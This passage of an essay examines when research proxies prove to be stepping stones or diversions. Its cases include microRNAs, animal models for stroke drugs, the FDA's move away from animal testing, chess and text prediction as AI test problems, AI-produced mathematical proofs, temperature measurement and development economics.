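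A sceptic in 1993 had a reasonable case, since nobody knew of another animal gene that worked this way. But biologists knew that bacteria controlled some genes with short matching RNAs. Ambros's group had also found working versions of *lin-4* in three related worm species, so evolution had preserved the gene for a long time. Several other worm genes that control development had turned out to have human counterparts. Ambros and his colleagues suggested in their paper that *lin-4* might be one of a class.

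The failure to find *lin-4* elsewhere meant little, because the available methods were bad at finding it. Biologists usually looked for related genes by testing whether a piece of DNA from one species would stick to DNA from another, and 22 letters gave them very little to work with. They had no complete animal genome to search. Suppose someone in 1993 put the chance of a human version at 30 per cent, and thought that a search would find one 10 per cent of the time if it existed. After a failed search, the chance should drop only to

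(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 0.28.

Researchers later found that people do have a close relative of *lin-4*. By then they could look up sequences in the fly and human genomes.

In 1993 nobody could have known that microRNAs were widespread in animals, or had good grounds for ruling it out. It was sensible to let a few laboratories continue, which was cheap, and to look again when the tools improved. Any promise of new drugs would have been a guess, but a funder who demanded proof of medical relevance would have stopped the work.

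### Stroke drugs that worked in animals

In 2006 Victoria O'Collins and colleagues counted 1,026 treatments for acute stroke that researchers had tested in the laboratory. Doctors had tried 114 of them in patients. In animal models of the most common kind of stroke, those 114 had improved outcomes by 31 per cent on average, compared with 24 per cent for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either researchers were not picking the best candidates for trials, or the animal results were little help in choosing them. Almost none of the drugs meant to protect brain cells helped patients. The main exception among stroke drugs was alteplase, which dissolves clots instead and had also worked in rabbits.

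Bad experiments explain part of this record. NXY-059, a drug that reduced brain damage in rats and monkeys, failed in a trial of more than 3,000 patients. A later review of the animal studies found a benefit of about 20 per cent in those that randomly assigned animals to treatment and about 53 per cent in those that did not report doing so. Researchers also tested many stroke drugs on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar mismatch in drugs for cardiac arrest. Animals received them about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped and patients after about 19.4 minutes, a difference that could have misled doctors even if the animals' biology had matched that of humans exactly.

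### Opposite conclusions from the same mice

More than 150 clinical trials of treatments developed in animals have failed to control inflammation in severely injured patients, according to *Evidence-Based Translation for the Genomic Responses of Murine Models*. In 2013 Junhee Seok and colleagues offered an explanation, based on comparing gene activity in people who had burns, injuries or a dose of bacterial toxin with gene activity in mice that had undergone the equivalent. Among nearly 5,000 genes whose activity changed in people, the size and direction of the change in mice were close to random, with an R-squared between the two species of 0 to 0.1. They concluded that the mouse responses "poorly mimic" the human diseases.

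Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa reanalysed the same data and published a paper with almost the same title in 2015, replacing "poorly" with "greatly". They looked only at genes that changed significantly in both species. Between 77 and 93 per cent of those genes changed in the same direction, and the rank correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.68.

An invented example shows how both results can be correct. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients. In mice, 180 of them change in the same direction, 20 change in the opposite direction, and 800 don't respond. Measurement noise makes half of those 800 appear to change in the same direction as in patients and half in the opposite direction. Another 300 genes respond in mice but not in patients.

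| Genes compared | Share that agree in direction |
|---|---|
| All that change in patients | (180 + 400) ÷ 1,000 = 58% |
| Those that change in both species | 180 ÷ 200 = 90% |
| All that change in mice | 180 ÷ 500 = 36% |

Seok's group made the first comparison, and Takao and Miyakawa made the second. The 90 per cent is good evidence that mice and people share part of their response to injury, because genes selected for changing in both species would still agree only half the time if the responses were unrelated. But identifying the shared genes requires the patients' results. A drug company that has only mouse data needs the figure in the last row, which neither headline gives.

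Weidner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, blamed the contradiction on analyses that depended on each group's choice of genes. They instead compared whole sets of related genes, which avoids an arbitrary cut-off for each gene, and found that only some of the mouse models resembled the human conditions. That finding is more useful than a verdict on mice in general. *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations*, an earlier commentary on Seok's paper, went much too far when it saw no reason to expect a better correlation in any other field.

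### How many treatments reach patients

Ineichen and colleagues combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. The table shows the progress of those first studied in animals at least ten years earlier.

| Type of disease | Treatments | Tested in people | Randomised trial | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
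| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

The overall figure depends heavily on circulatory disease, which supplied more than half of the treatments. Among the rest, about one in ten won approval. The 5 per cent is the approval rate for treatments that had been tested in animals, whatever the result, though *The 5% Problem*, a paper on how researchers responded to the figure, describes it as the success rate for drugs that worked in animals. Half of the treatments Ineichen and colleagues counted were never tried in people. For 31 per cent of those that were, the first published animal study came *after* the first human one, so animal results can't have persuaded doctors to try them.

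Their abstract also reports an "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and in people, which compares how often studies of the same treatment were positive in each. If a useless drug got good results in 80 per cent of careless animal studies and the same share of careless human studies, its concordance would be 100 per cent. For the 62 treatments in this analysis, 79 per cent of animal studies were positive, compared with 62 per cent of clinical studies and 50 per cent of randomised trials. The drop in randomised trials suggests that some of the early agreement came from weak studies in both animals and people.

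Results for injuries are similar. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* traced 83 drugs that had gone from studies in small rodents to human trials. Regulators had approved 3 of them as new drugs for the use tested in the animals, and 29 for other uses.

### The American plan to test on fewer animals

The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) puts the failure rate of drugs that appear safe in animals at more than 90 per cent. That figure alone is a weak argument against animal tests. If 2 per cent of all candidate drugs were good enough to approve, but 10 per cent of those that passed animal tests were, the tests would have raised the chance of picking a good drug fivefold.

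Individual disasters are better evidence. In 2006 six healthy volunteers suffered multiple organ failure after taking TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at up to 500 times the dose. The antibody's target works differently in monkeys and humans. The FDA adds that tests on human blood and immune cells can now predict such reactions. But human cells in a dish are also a proxy for a patient, and in a paper the FDA cites on the case, tests on whole blood predicted this reaction poorly, although some other cell tests did better.

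In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to replace animal safety tests with human cells, miniature organs on chips and computer models where these are good enough, starting with antibodies. The Scientist's *Is This the End of Animal Testing?* quotes the agency's aim of making animal studies "the exception rather than the norm" within three to five years. A year later the agency announced that it had met its first-year goals, but several steps were still draft guidance, including one that would reduce or eliminate six-month monkey studies for some antibodies.

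On 21 September 2026 the FDA issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. Companies may use other methods where appropriate, but the rule doesn't ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. In July the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would require the agency to fully carry out an earlier law on alternatives to animal testing, according to Ripon Advance's *House advances Carter's bipartisan bill to reduce animal testing in drug development* (2026). The plan is mainly about safety, so it would do little about stroke drugs that are safe but don't work.

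### Finding a mechanism and predicting a drug's effect

Human genes could replace about half of the yeast genes in the Texas experiment. This is an excellent rate for biologists looking for mechanisms, because they can check each finding in human cells and drop those that don't carry over. One discovery like *hedgehog* can justify studying many genes that matter only in flies. But a test of new drugs that gave the right answer half the time would be no better than tossing a coin, and its mistakes would harm patients.

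Species need to have less in common for a mechanism to carry over than for a drug's effect to do so. Flies and people can use the same signal to build different things. A drug's effect also depends on the dose, how quickly the liver breaks the drug down, how ill the patient is and what else the drug acts on. Vismodegib blocks the hedgehog signal in people as intended, but it commonly causes muscle cramps and loss of taste, which nobody could have predicted from fly embryos.

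MRX34, a drug that imitated a natural human microRNA, had the same problem. It shrank liver tumours in mice, but four patients died in its first human trial, which the developer stopped in 2016 because of severe immune reactions. The natural microRNA does restrain cell growth in people, but the developer could not predict from this how patients' immune systems would react to the drug.

Animal tests can also make a good drug look bad, and those mistakes are harder to count because the drug never reaches human trials. In 1940, Howard Florey's group in Oxford found that penicillin saved infected mice. Penicillin often kills guinea pigs, so the group might well have given up on the drug if it had started with guinea pigs instead.

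## Chess, text prediction and mathematics as test problems for AI

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of expensive computer time for chess at a physics institute by saying that chess was the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. AI researchers hoped to learn about intelligence in general from chess, as geneticists had learned about heredity in general from fruit flies.

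*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) tells the history of this bet. The mathematician Claude Shannon gave the reasons for it in 1950. Chess has exact rules and a clear goal, and it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. People also generally thought that it required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking". The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1973 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

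Chess also had practical advantages. Players had already recorded thousands of games in a notation that was easy to convert for a computer, and they had a numerical rating system. Chess programmers could therefore demonstrate steady progress while language researchers had little to show, which helped when governments cut AI funding in the 1970s.

### Very fast fruit flies

Shannon described two ways to program a computer for chess. It could examine only the promising moves, as people do, or examine nearly every move to a fixed depth, using a procedure called minimax. In minimax, the computer scores each position at that depth, for instance by counting 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and then works backwards to choose a move.

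Suppose the computer is choosing between moves A and B. After A, the opponent has two replies, which lead to scores of +3 and −2 for the computer. After B, the two replies lead to +1 and 0. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the computer, so A is worth −2 and B is worth 0, and the computer plays B. If it looks at B first, it can drop A as soon as it sees the −2, without examining the other reply. This shortcut, called alpha–beta pruning, avoids a great deal of computation without changing the result.

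Shannon preferred the selective method and expected minimax to play slowly and badly. But minimax was easy to program, hard to break and played better on faster computers. After a minimax program won the American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the alternatives.

John McCarthy, who helped found the field of AI, complained in a draft paper that chess programming had rarely pursued scientific aims and had become more like a sport and a business (McCarthy, 1989). He made the complaint famous eight years later, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

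He named three abilities that human players have and that problems harder than chess would require. Players ignore most moves without examining them. They recognise that a move is bad because a similar one was bad in a similar position. They also split the board into parts, think about each part and then consider how the parts interact. Early programs used the first two abilities, but programmers dropped them because raw computing power won more games.

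McCarthy illustrated the third with a board 32 squares wide instead of 8. With about 40 possible moves per turn, looking four turns ahead on a normal board means examining 40⁴, or about 2.6 million, lines of play. If the wide board offers 160 moves per turn, it means examining 160⁴, or about 655 million. A player who could treat the wide board as four ordinary boards would need to examine only about 10 million. McCarthy thought people would play almost as well as before, while the programs of 1997 would play much worse.

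### What Deep Blue's victory taught

Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, partly on 480 chips designed for chess. Its victory showed that a machine without general intelligence could play better than any person, so Simon's inference was wrong. Skill at chess may well be a sign of intelligence in people, who all play with the same kind of brain. Deep Blue played well by a different method and without that intelligence, much as evacetrapib improved patients' cholesterol without preventing heart attacks.

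McDermott (1997) argued in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that the machine was unintelligent because it was so narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. Many commentators dismissed it because its search was "blind", and concluded, roughly, that a machine must think as people do to be intelligent. Deep Blue did not show this. McDermott argued that the blindness proved nothing, since any real explanation of intelligence will describe it in terms of small steps that are not intelligent themselves, like the firing of single neurons.

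In March 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton published an essay, "The Bitter Lesson", arguing that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight, with chess as one of his main examples. McCarthy had wanted chess tournaments to limit computing power severely so that programmers would have to think harder. On Sutton's view, that limit would have steered them away from the methods that worked.

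Go gave both men some support. Minimax was nearly useless because a position can offer up to 361 moves, and McCarthy had said that a Go program would have to ignore most of them. AlphaGo, which beat one of the best human players in 2016, did ignore most of them. But its neural network had learned which moves to ignore by training on enormous numbers of positions, and nobody had programmed it to split the board into parts, a step McCarthy had called "absolutely necessary". The Computer History Museum treats AlphaGo's victory as a sign of the turn to the neural networks behind present AI. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, used one learning method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, so chess served as a fruit fly again, six years after Ensmenger's history concluded that it had had no "second act".

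Ensmenger also argues that chess distracted AI research as a whole from more productive work. He documents well how minimax displaced other approaches to chess, but his wider claim is harder to judge. AI researchers in the 1970s also worked on vision, language and programs that imitated medical experts, and he does not estimate how many people or how much money chess diverted from that work.

### Guessing the next word

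Shannon also studied text prediction. In 1951 he published experiments in which people guessed the next letter of an English passage, to find out how predictable the language is. Language models do the same with words (or fragments of words), assigning a probability to each one that could come next. The test takes very little work to set up, because any text already contains the answers.

The usual score is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist has since proposed as a yardstick for limits on AI. For a text of *N* words, to which a model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ as each came up,

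perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*N*).

Suppose a text has four words, and the model gave the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying the inverses of these probabilities gives 2 × 4 × 8 × 4 = 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, which is the model's perplexity. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. If the model had given the last word a probability of only 1/4,096, its perplexity would have been about 22.6. Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce the logarithm of its perplexity.

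Engineers working on speech recognition introduced perplexity as a proxy in the 1970s and lowered it mainly by counting how often each word followed the two before it. Their models helped computers choose between words that sound alike, although a lower perplexity did not always mean fewer transcription mistakes. For decades, lowering perplexity did not produce a model that could hold a conversation.

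In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a neural network that it had trained only to predict the text of about 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could also translate, summarise and answer questions without specific training, though mostly badly. Its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it correctly answered about 4 per cent of a set of factual questions. The sample that attracted most attention was a fluent news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes.

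Leo Gao, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that period in a comment on a post in which John Wentworth accused alignment researchers of streetlighting. When GPT-2 appeared, Gao wrote, it was unclear whether its writing about unicorns was a first step towards general intelligence or a "random amusement" that people would soon forget. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the 2020 paper that showed how predictably such models improve with size. Gao had a reason to stress this uncertainty, having written the comment to defend some alignment research that also looks unimpressive so far, but the record of GPT-2's abilities supports the recollection.

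In the 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that prediction error (the logarithm of perplexity) fell smoothly as models grew. With enough data and computing power, a model ten times larger had an error about 16 per cent lower. Their formula did not predict which tasks a model with a lower error would be able to do. Later that year OpenAI reported that the largest version of GPT-3 almost always added two-digit numbers correctly, while the next largest, about a thirteenth of the size, did so only about half the time. The prediction error showed no unusual change between the two models.

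Text prediction probably succeeded because text is about almost everything. A model has to multiply to predict reliably what follows "23 × 17 =", and working out who committed the crime helps it predict the name at the end of a detective story. Prediction was not enough by itself, so developers also trained their models with human ratings and with problems whose answers a computer could check. The mathematician Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, recalls that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers. By the time he wrote, they were resolving major open questions on their own.

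### Theorems without understanding

Mathematics has become a test problem for AI. In Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, the mathematician Michael Harris says that the industry has committed extraordinary resources to the idea that proving theorems by machine is the key to reasoning in general. The companies therefore treat a solved problem as a proxy for a model's capability, though many mathematicians regard it as a proxy for something else.

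On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. One of them, Terence Tao, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before (Howlett, 2026).

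The medallists explain why the proxy used to work. Solving a famous problem nearly always required a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn it from a textbook. If a machine produces the proof, and its owners rush to announce it and move on to the next problem, people may gain no understanding from it. This is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, because the link between proofs and understanding held only while people produced the proofs.

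Others value the solutions themselves. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, writes that some mathematicians want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others want to solve problems and seek understanding because it helps them do so. He does not think either temperament is wrong. He had little to gain from saying this, because his group in Cambridge had tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models had just removed one of its main motives by succeeding without that knowledge.

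Antieau (2026), in *Fast math/slow math*, points out that science and engineering depend on mathematics, and that mathematicians can't expect to keep their place in society if they refuse tools that would help. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), calling understanding in some sense a luxury. He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never fully understood, and that nobody misses the days when finding one's longitude took great skill.

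Nguyen's employer competes in this race, but the argument is sound for any theorem that people need to be true. An engineer can use a checked result whether or not anyone finds the proof illuminating. The argument is weaker for the famous problems that companies choose for publicity. Few engineers needed to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, and much of the problem's value lay in what people expected to learn by solving it.

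Several critics replied that mathematicians had built this proxy themselves. M. Levent Doğan, in the second of the two responses, says it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, doubts that the profession ever put understanding first. The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, adds that nobody complained about the benchmark before a machine met it, even when Grigori Perelman solved another of the prize problems alone.

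Perelman is a poor example, because his proof contained methods that other mathematicians spent years working through, so in his case the proxy worked. The complaint is also older than Gans suggests. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that the aim of mathematics was human understanding rather than a supply of theorems. In April 2026, Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* mocked a profession that gives its best jobs to people who prove the hardest theorems and no credit for explaining them. In August, *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) called theorems and proofs the "countable part" of the subject, a residue of the real work. The charge of hypocrisy is fairer, since few universities had changed whom they hired.

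In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) asks which proxy should replace proofs and proposes academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations". That might help for a while, but explanations would then become a target for optimisation too, and machines can also write them.

### Telling the proxies apart in advance

Chess in 1950 and text prediction in 2019 could both be scored easily and exactly, and it was plausible that a high score in either required thought. But the method used to raise the score mattered at least as much as the choice of test. People lowered perplexity for forty years by counting words and got nothing general from it, while AlphaZero's way of learning chess also worked for Go.

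One visible difference was whether a method that raised the score also helped with other tasks. By the 1970s it was clear that improving a minimax chess program made it better only at chess, and McCarthy was complaining about this well before Deep Blue won. GPT-2 could do several things besides predict text, but some earlier approaches that failed had also handled more than one task. In the late 1950s Simon and his colleague Allen Newell built a program called the "General Problem Solver", which handled logic exercises and several kinds of puzzle but never got much further.

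OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and the larger versions, which predicted text better, also tended to do better at the other tasks. Drug researchers look for the same pattern when they check whether the treatments that improve a marker most also help patients most. The GPT-2 results were thin evidence for a prediction about general intelligence, because they came from four models and a handful of tests, and even the largest model failed almost completely on some of those tests. But they were enough to justify building a larger model to see whether the trend continued.

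Mathematicians can check AI's proofs in a similar way, by seeing whether people who study them use the ideas to solve other problems. By the medallists' own account this can take years, so people may still learn a good deal from the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026.

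## What separates stepping stones from diversions

Viral load and extra heartbeats were both plausible markers that doctors could measure cheaply. Research on viral load was a stepping stone, meaning work on a proxy that later helps with the target. Research on extra heartbeats was a diversion, which uses up effort or gives false confidence without helping. Six conditions might explain why some proxies turn out so much better than others:

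1. The proxy and the target share a known mechanism.
2. People eventually observe the target, so they can correct the proxy.
3. Nobody and nothing earns a reward for gaming the proxy.
4. Some people keep working on what the proxy omits.
5. People can survive their errors and reverse them.
6. Researchers have a rule for when to move on.

The list comes from a handful of cases, so its items are hypotheses, and other cases might have led to a different list. The table scores eight cases by what was true while people relied on the proxy. A historian of any of these cases could dispute some of the scores.

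| Case | Known mechanism | Target observed | No gaming | Omissions studied | Errors survivable | Rule for moving on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body counts in Vietnam | no | no | no | yes | no | no | Diversion |
| Extra heartbeats | partly | yes | partly | yes | partly | partly | Diversion |
| Viral load in HIV | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly | no | Stepping stone |
| Economic models without banks | partly | partly | partly | yes | partly | no | Mixed |
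| Flies and worms, for mechanisms | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | Stepping stone |
| Rodents, for stroke drugs | partly | yes | partly | partly | yes | no | Diversion |
| Minimax chess | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | Diversion |
| Text prediction | no | yes | partly | yes | yes | no | Stepping stone |

Almost every case had people working on what the proxy left out, and almost none had a rule for moving on, so neither condition can explain much of the difference in results. Two of the three stepping stones began without a known mechanism. People could observe the target in all three, but also in three of the four diversions, so some way of checking the proxy against the target looks necessary but not sufficient. Being able to survive errors also looks necessary wherever a field has to learn by making them. The other four conditions seem helpful but not necessary.

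The conditions came from these eight cases, so the cases were bound to fit them fairly well. Thermometers, genetic maps and development economics are a slightly fairer test.

### Knowing the mechanism

HIV causes AIDS, so doctors had a good reason to expect that a drug that cleared the virus would keep patients well. But biologists chose to study flies and worms before they knew how many genes those animals share with people, and in 2019 nobody could explain in detail why predicting text should teach a model to translate. Some mechanism presumably has to connect the easier problem to the harder one, or success would be a fluke, but that doesn't help researchers who must choose a problem before they find the mechanism.

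Knowing a mechanism doesn't guarantee success either, because two systems can share a mechanism and differ in other ways that matter. Krugman's *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* describes a model of the weather that the meteorologist Dave Fultz built from a dish-pan of water. Fultz put the pan on a slowly rotating turntable and heated its rim, to imitate the Earth's spin and warm equator. The water formed a steady flow like the trade winds, shifting eddies like storms, and a fast ribbon like the jet stream. These two shared causes were enough to reproduce the general pattern of the weather, but nobody could have used the pan to forecast rain in Chicago. A shared mechanism was also not enough for the microRNA drug MRX34.

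### Improving a thermometer without knowing the temperature

The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists improved a proxy without independent access to its target. An early thermometer showed how far a liquid had expanded. To convert this into a temperature, scientists had to know how the liquid expands as it warms, which they could find out only with a thermometer they already trusted.

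A thermometer's reading depended heavily on the liquid inside it. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the book, compares mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which liquid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water and calculating how warm the mixture should be. Mercury came closest to his calculation, but he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which the chemist John Dalton later denied.

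In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault asked only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury in crystal glass read 360.5 and mercury in ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers that Regnault filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. As Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, this didn't prove that air gave the true temperature, only that it was more consistent than its rivals. At 320 degrees, a thermometer filled with another gas read about 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer.

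Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start from existing knowledge that they have some reason to doubt, and use it to refine or correct itself. NYU's notes give the example of Daniel Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. A vessel hotter or colder than the mixture would change its temperature, so he needed one that was already at the temperature he was trying to measure.

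Chang's solution is to guess and repeat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mixture would be at 60 degrees if the vessel had no effect, and that the fluids count five times as much as the vessel in the final temperature. The experimenter starts with the vessel at 50. The reading is

(5 × 60 + 50) ÷ 6 = 58.3.

He sets the vessel to 58.3, repeats the experiment and gets 59.7, then sets it to 59.7 and gets 59.95. Each round cuts the error to a sixth. He doesn't need to know the answer is 60, because he can stop when the reading matches the vessel's starting temperature.

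This removes the vessel's error but not the thermometer's. If the thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the experimenter will settle confidently on 63 when the true value is 60. Scientists therefore also compared instruments that worked in different ways. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which produces an electric current that depends on temperature and which he had checked against an air thermometer. He got −40.5 degrees, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. The modern value is −38.8, so all the readings were slightly too low, but they were much closer than they would have been if the instruments had not been responding to the same thing. Later in the century, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) developed a theory of temperature that explained why gas thermometers had done so well.

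So a proxy can improve even when nobody can observe the target, but it needs a test that it could fail and people who change their approach when it does. The stroke researchers had such a test in their trials on patients but made little use of it. After earlier drugs had failed in patients, they went on testing new ones in much the same animals.

Iteration may not work for every target. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (Cupples, 2018) argues that iteration led to definite values for temperature but can't do the same for quality of life. People can standardise what "temperature" means, but they can always raise new questions about what makes a life go well, and the answers depend on the context. The security of a Vietnamese village or understanding in mathematics may be more like quality of life than temperature. If so, several measures might agree only because they are based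 on the same narrow idea of the target.

### Errors that point to their cause

The philosopher William Wimsatt argues in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* (1987) that a model's mistakes can be the most useful thing about it, as long as scientists can trace them to a particular assumption. His main example is Alfred Sturtevant's 1913 genetic map of the fruit fly.

Paired chromosomes swap segments when an animal makes eggs or sperm. Genes that are far apart on a chromosome are more likely to end up separated, so Sturtevant used the frequency of separation, *R*, as a proxy for distance. If gene B lies between A and C, the distances should add up:

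*R*(AB) + *R*(BC) = *R*(AC).

For genes close together they did. For distant genes, *R*(AC) came out too low. Sturtevant realised that two swaps between A and C would put the genes back together, so that he would count no swap at all. In 1919 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out how large this error should be if swaps happen at random along the chromosome:

*R* = ½(1 − e^(−2*D*)),

where *D* is the average number of swaps between the two genes. If *D* is 0.5 between A and B and another 0.5 between B and C, the formula gives 31.6 per cent for each pair. Adding them would predict 63.2 per cent for A and C, but the formula gives 43.2.

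Real flies didn't follow this pattern exactly either. Sturtevant had found fewer double swaps than chance would produce, and inferred that one swap hinders another nearby. Geneticists had been led to double swaps and to this interference by separate failures of the simple model. They still couldn't see where the genes were until 1934, when they learned to locate them by the visible bands on the fly's giant salivary chromosomes. They found that the maps had the genes in the right order but the distances between them out of proportion.

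Wimsatt thinks some false models are so wrong, or so hard to analyse, that scientists should look for others. A model with enough adjustable parts can also fit the data whatever its faults, which hides the need for a better one. Paul Romer made this kind of complaint about imaginary shocks in macroeconomics. If economists attribute all of a model's errors to shocks, they can't tell which assumptions caused the errors.

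Wimsatt also warns that people repairing a model tend to add detail to the parts already in it, even when the problem is what they left out. The American command in Vietnam did something similar when it collected scores of measures without agreeing on a strategy.

### Rewards for improving the proxy

Rewarding people for improving a proxy doesn't always ruin it, though rewards helped to ruin body counts and rat tails as measures. Regulators approved statins and HIV drugs based on markers, and the drugs saved lives and made companies a great deal of money. The makers of the heartbeat drugs had the same kind of incentive, but their drugs had a worse result. The effect of a reward depends on whether people can easily improve the proxy without doing anything for the target.

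Chess is the best counterexample in the table. Minimax programs and AlphaZero were both built to win games, but only AlphaZero's method also worked for Go. Removing the prize for winning would have discouraged work on both.

Rewards can affect which problems people choose, even if nobody cheats on the answers. *How to choose a good scientific problem* (2009) complains that scientists seldom discuss this choice openly, so it is easy for a young researcher to pick whatever will lead to a paper in a valued journal and then a job. This is closer to the strict streetlight effect. The resulting paper may be sound, so the researcher isn't gaming a measure, and tighter rules against cheating would not help.

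### Maps of Africa and development economics

Krugman argues that improving a method can temporarily destroy knowledge. Fifteenth-century European maps of Africa, based on travellers' reports, showed Timbuktu and the River Niger, but also regions where men had their mouths in their stomachs. Over the next three centuries mapmakers became stricter about evidence. They drew the coast almost perfectly but left most of the interior blank, because few reliable people had been there with a sextant and a compass. By the end of the nineteenth century explorers had filled it in again, far more accurately.

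Krugman thinks the same thing happened to development economics. In the 1940s and 1950s, economists such as Paul Rosenstein-Rodan and Albert Hirschman argued that a poor country could be trapped in poverty. A modern factory is profitable only if enough people can afford its goods, and they can't until other modern factories pay them higher wages. The argument relied on economies of scale, which economists didn't yet know how to model formally in an economy with many large firms. As journals came to expect formal models, the argument disappeared. By the 1970s, when Krugman was a student, it seemed meaningless.

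In 1989 Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a simple model of the trap. In a version with invented numbers, 10 workers are available to make each good. With traditional methods each worker makes one unit, which sells for one traditional wage, so output is 10. A modern factory needs 4 workers to keep it running and half a worker for each unit, so 10 workers could make (10 − 4) ÷ 0.5 = 12. But the factory has to pay 15 per cent above the traditional wage.

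If one factory opens alone, it can sell only 10 units, because its customers are no richer than before. It needs 4 + 5 = 9 workers, who cost 9 × 1.15 = 10.35, so it loses money. If every industry modernises at once, each factory sells 12 units and pays 10 × 1.15 = 11.5, so they all make a profit, but no firm wants to go first. Krugman says that before 1989 many economists thought the idea that firms could get stuck this way was nonsense, since firms would surely adopt a better technology if there was one.

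This history counts against the claim that a field needs people who keep working on what its proxy omits. Hirschman and his followers did that work, but they rejected formal models and worked outside the mainstream, where, in Krugman's view, their ideas died out. Modellers later revived the ideas. The 1989 model formalised an argument that Rosenstein-Rodan had published in 1943, so the written record mattered. It may be enough for a field to keep a readable record of what it has set aside. Having people work on the omissions isn't sufficient, as the officials in charge of pacification in Vietnam found.

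Krugman suspects that this kind of temporary ignorance is unavoidable if a field is to progress. He notes that meteorologists ignored the look of the sky for decades while they studied wind and air pressure, until Norwegian scientists showed in 1919 that clouds reveal an approaching storm. His own account of economics fits this view less well. He writes that the 1989 model has three pages, two equations and one diagram, and that someone could apparently have written it in 1955. If so, the tools were no great obstacle, and economists lost some thirty years because the people interested in the trap disliked simple models and the modelers weren't interested in it.

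### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

Whether people can survive a mistake affects how much harm a bad proxy does and whether anyone can learn from it, but not how well the proxy tracks its target. Suppose a field makes ten decisions using a proxy that is right nine times in ten. On average, one decision will be wrong. That is a good record if the field can reverse the mistake. But if any mistake would be fatal, the chance of surviving all ten decisions is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

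Biologists risked little by studying worms, because a gene that turned out to matter only in worms would have wasted only some laboratory time. Cardiologists were wrong to think that suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs would protect patients, and patients died as a result, but medicine as a field survived to run the trial and stop using the drugs that way.

The risk of an irreversible error isn't always a reason to avoid relying on a proxy, because waiting can also do irreversible harm, as it did to people with AIDS in the early 1990s.

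### When to leave an easier problem

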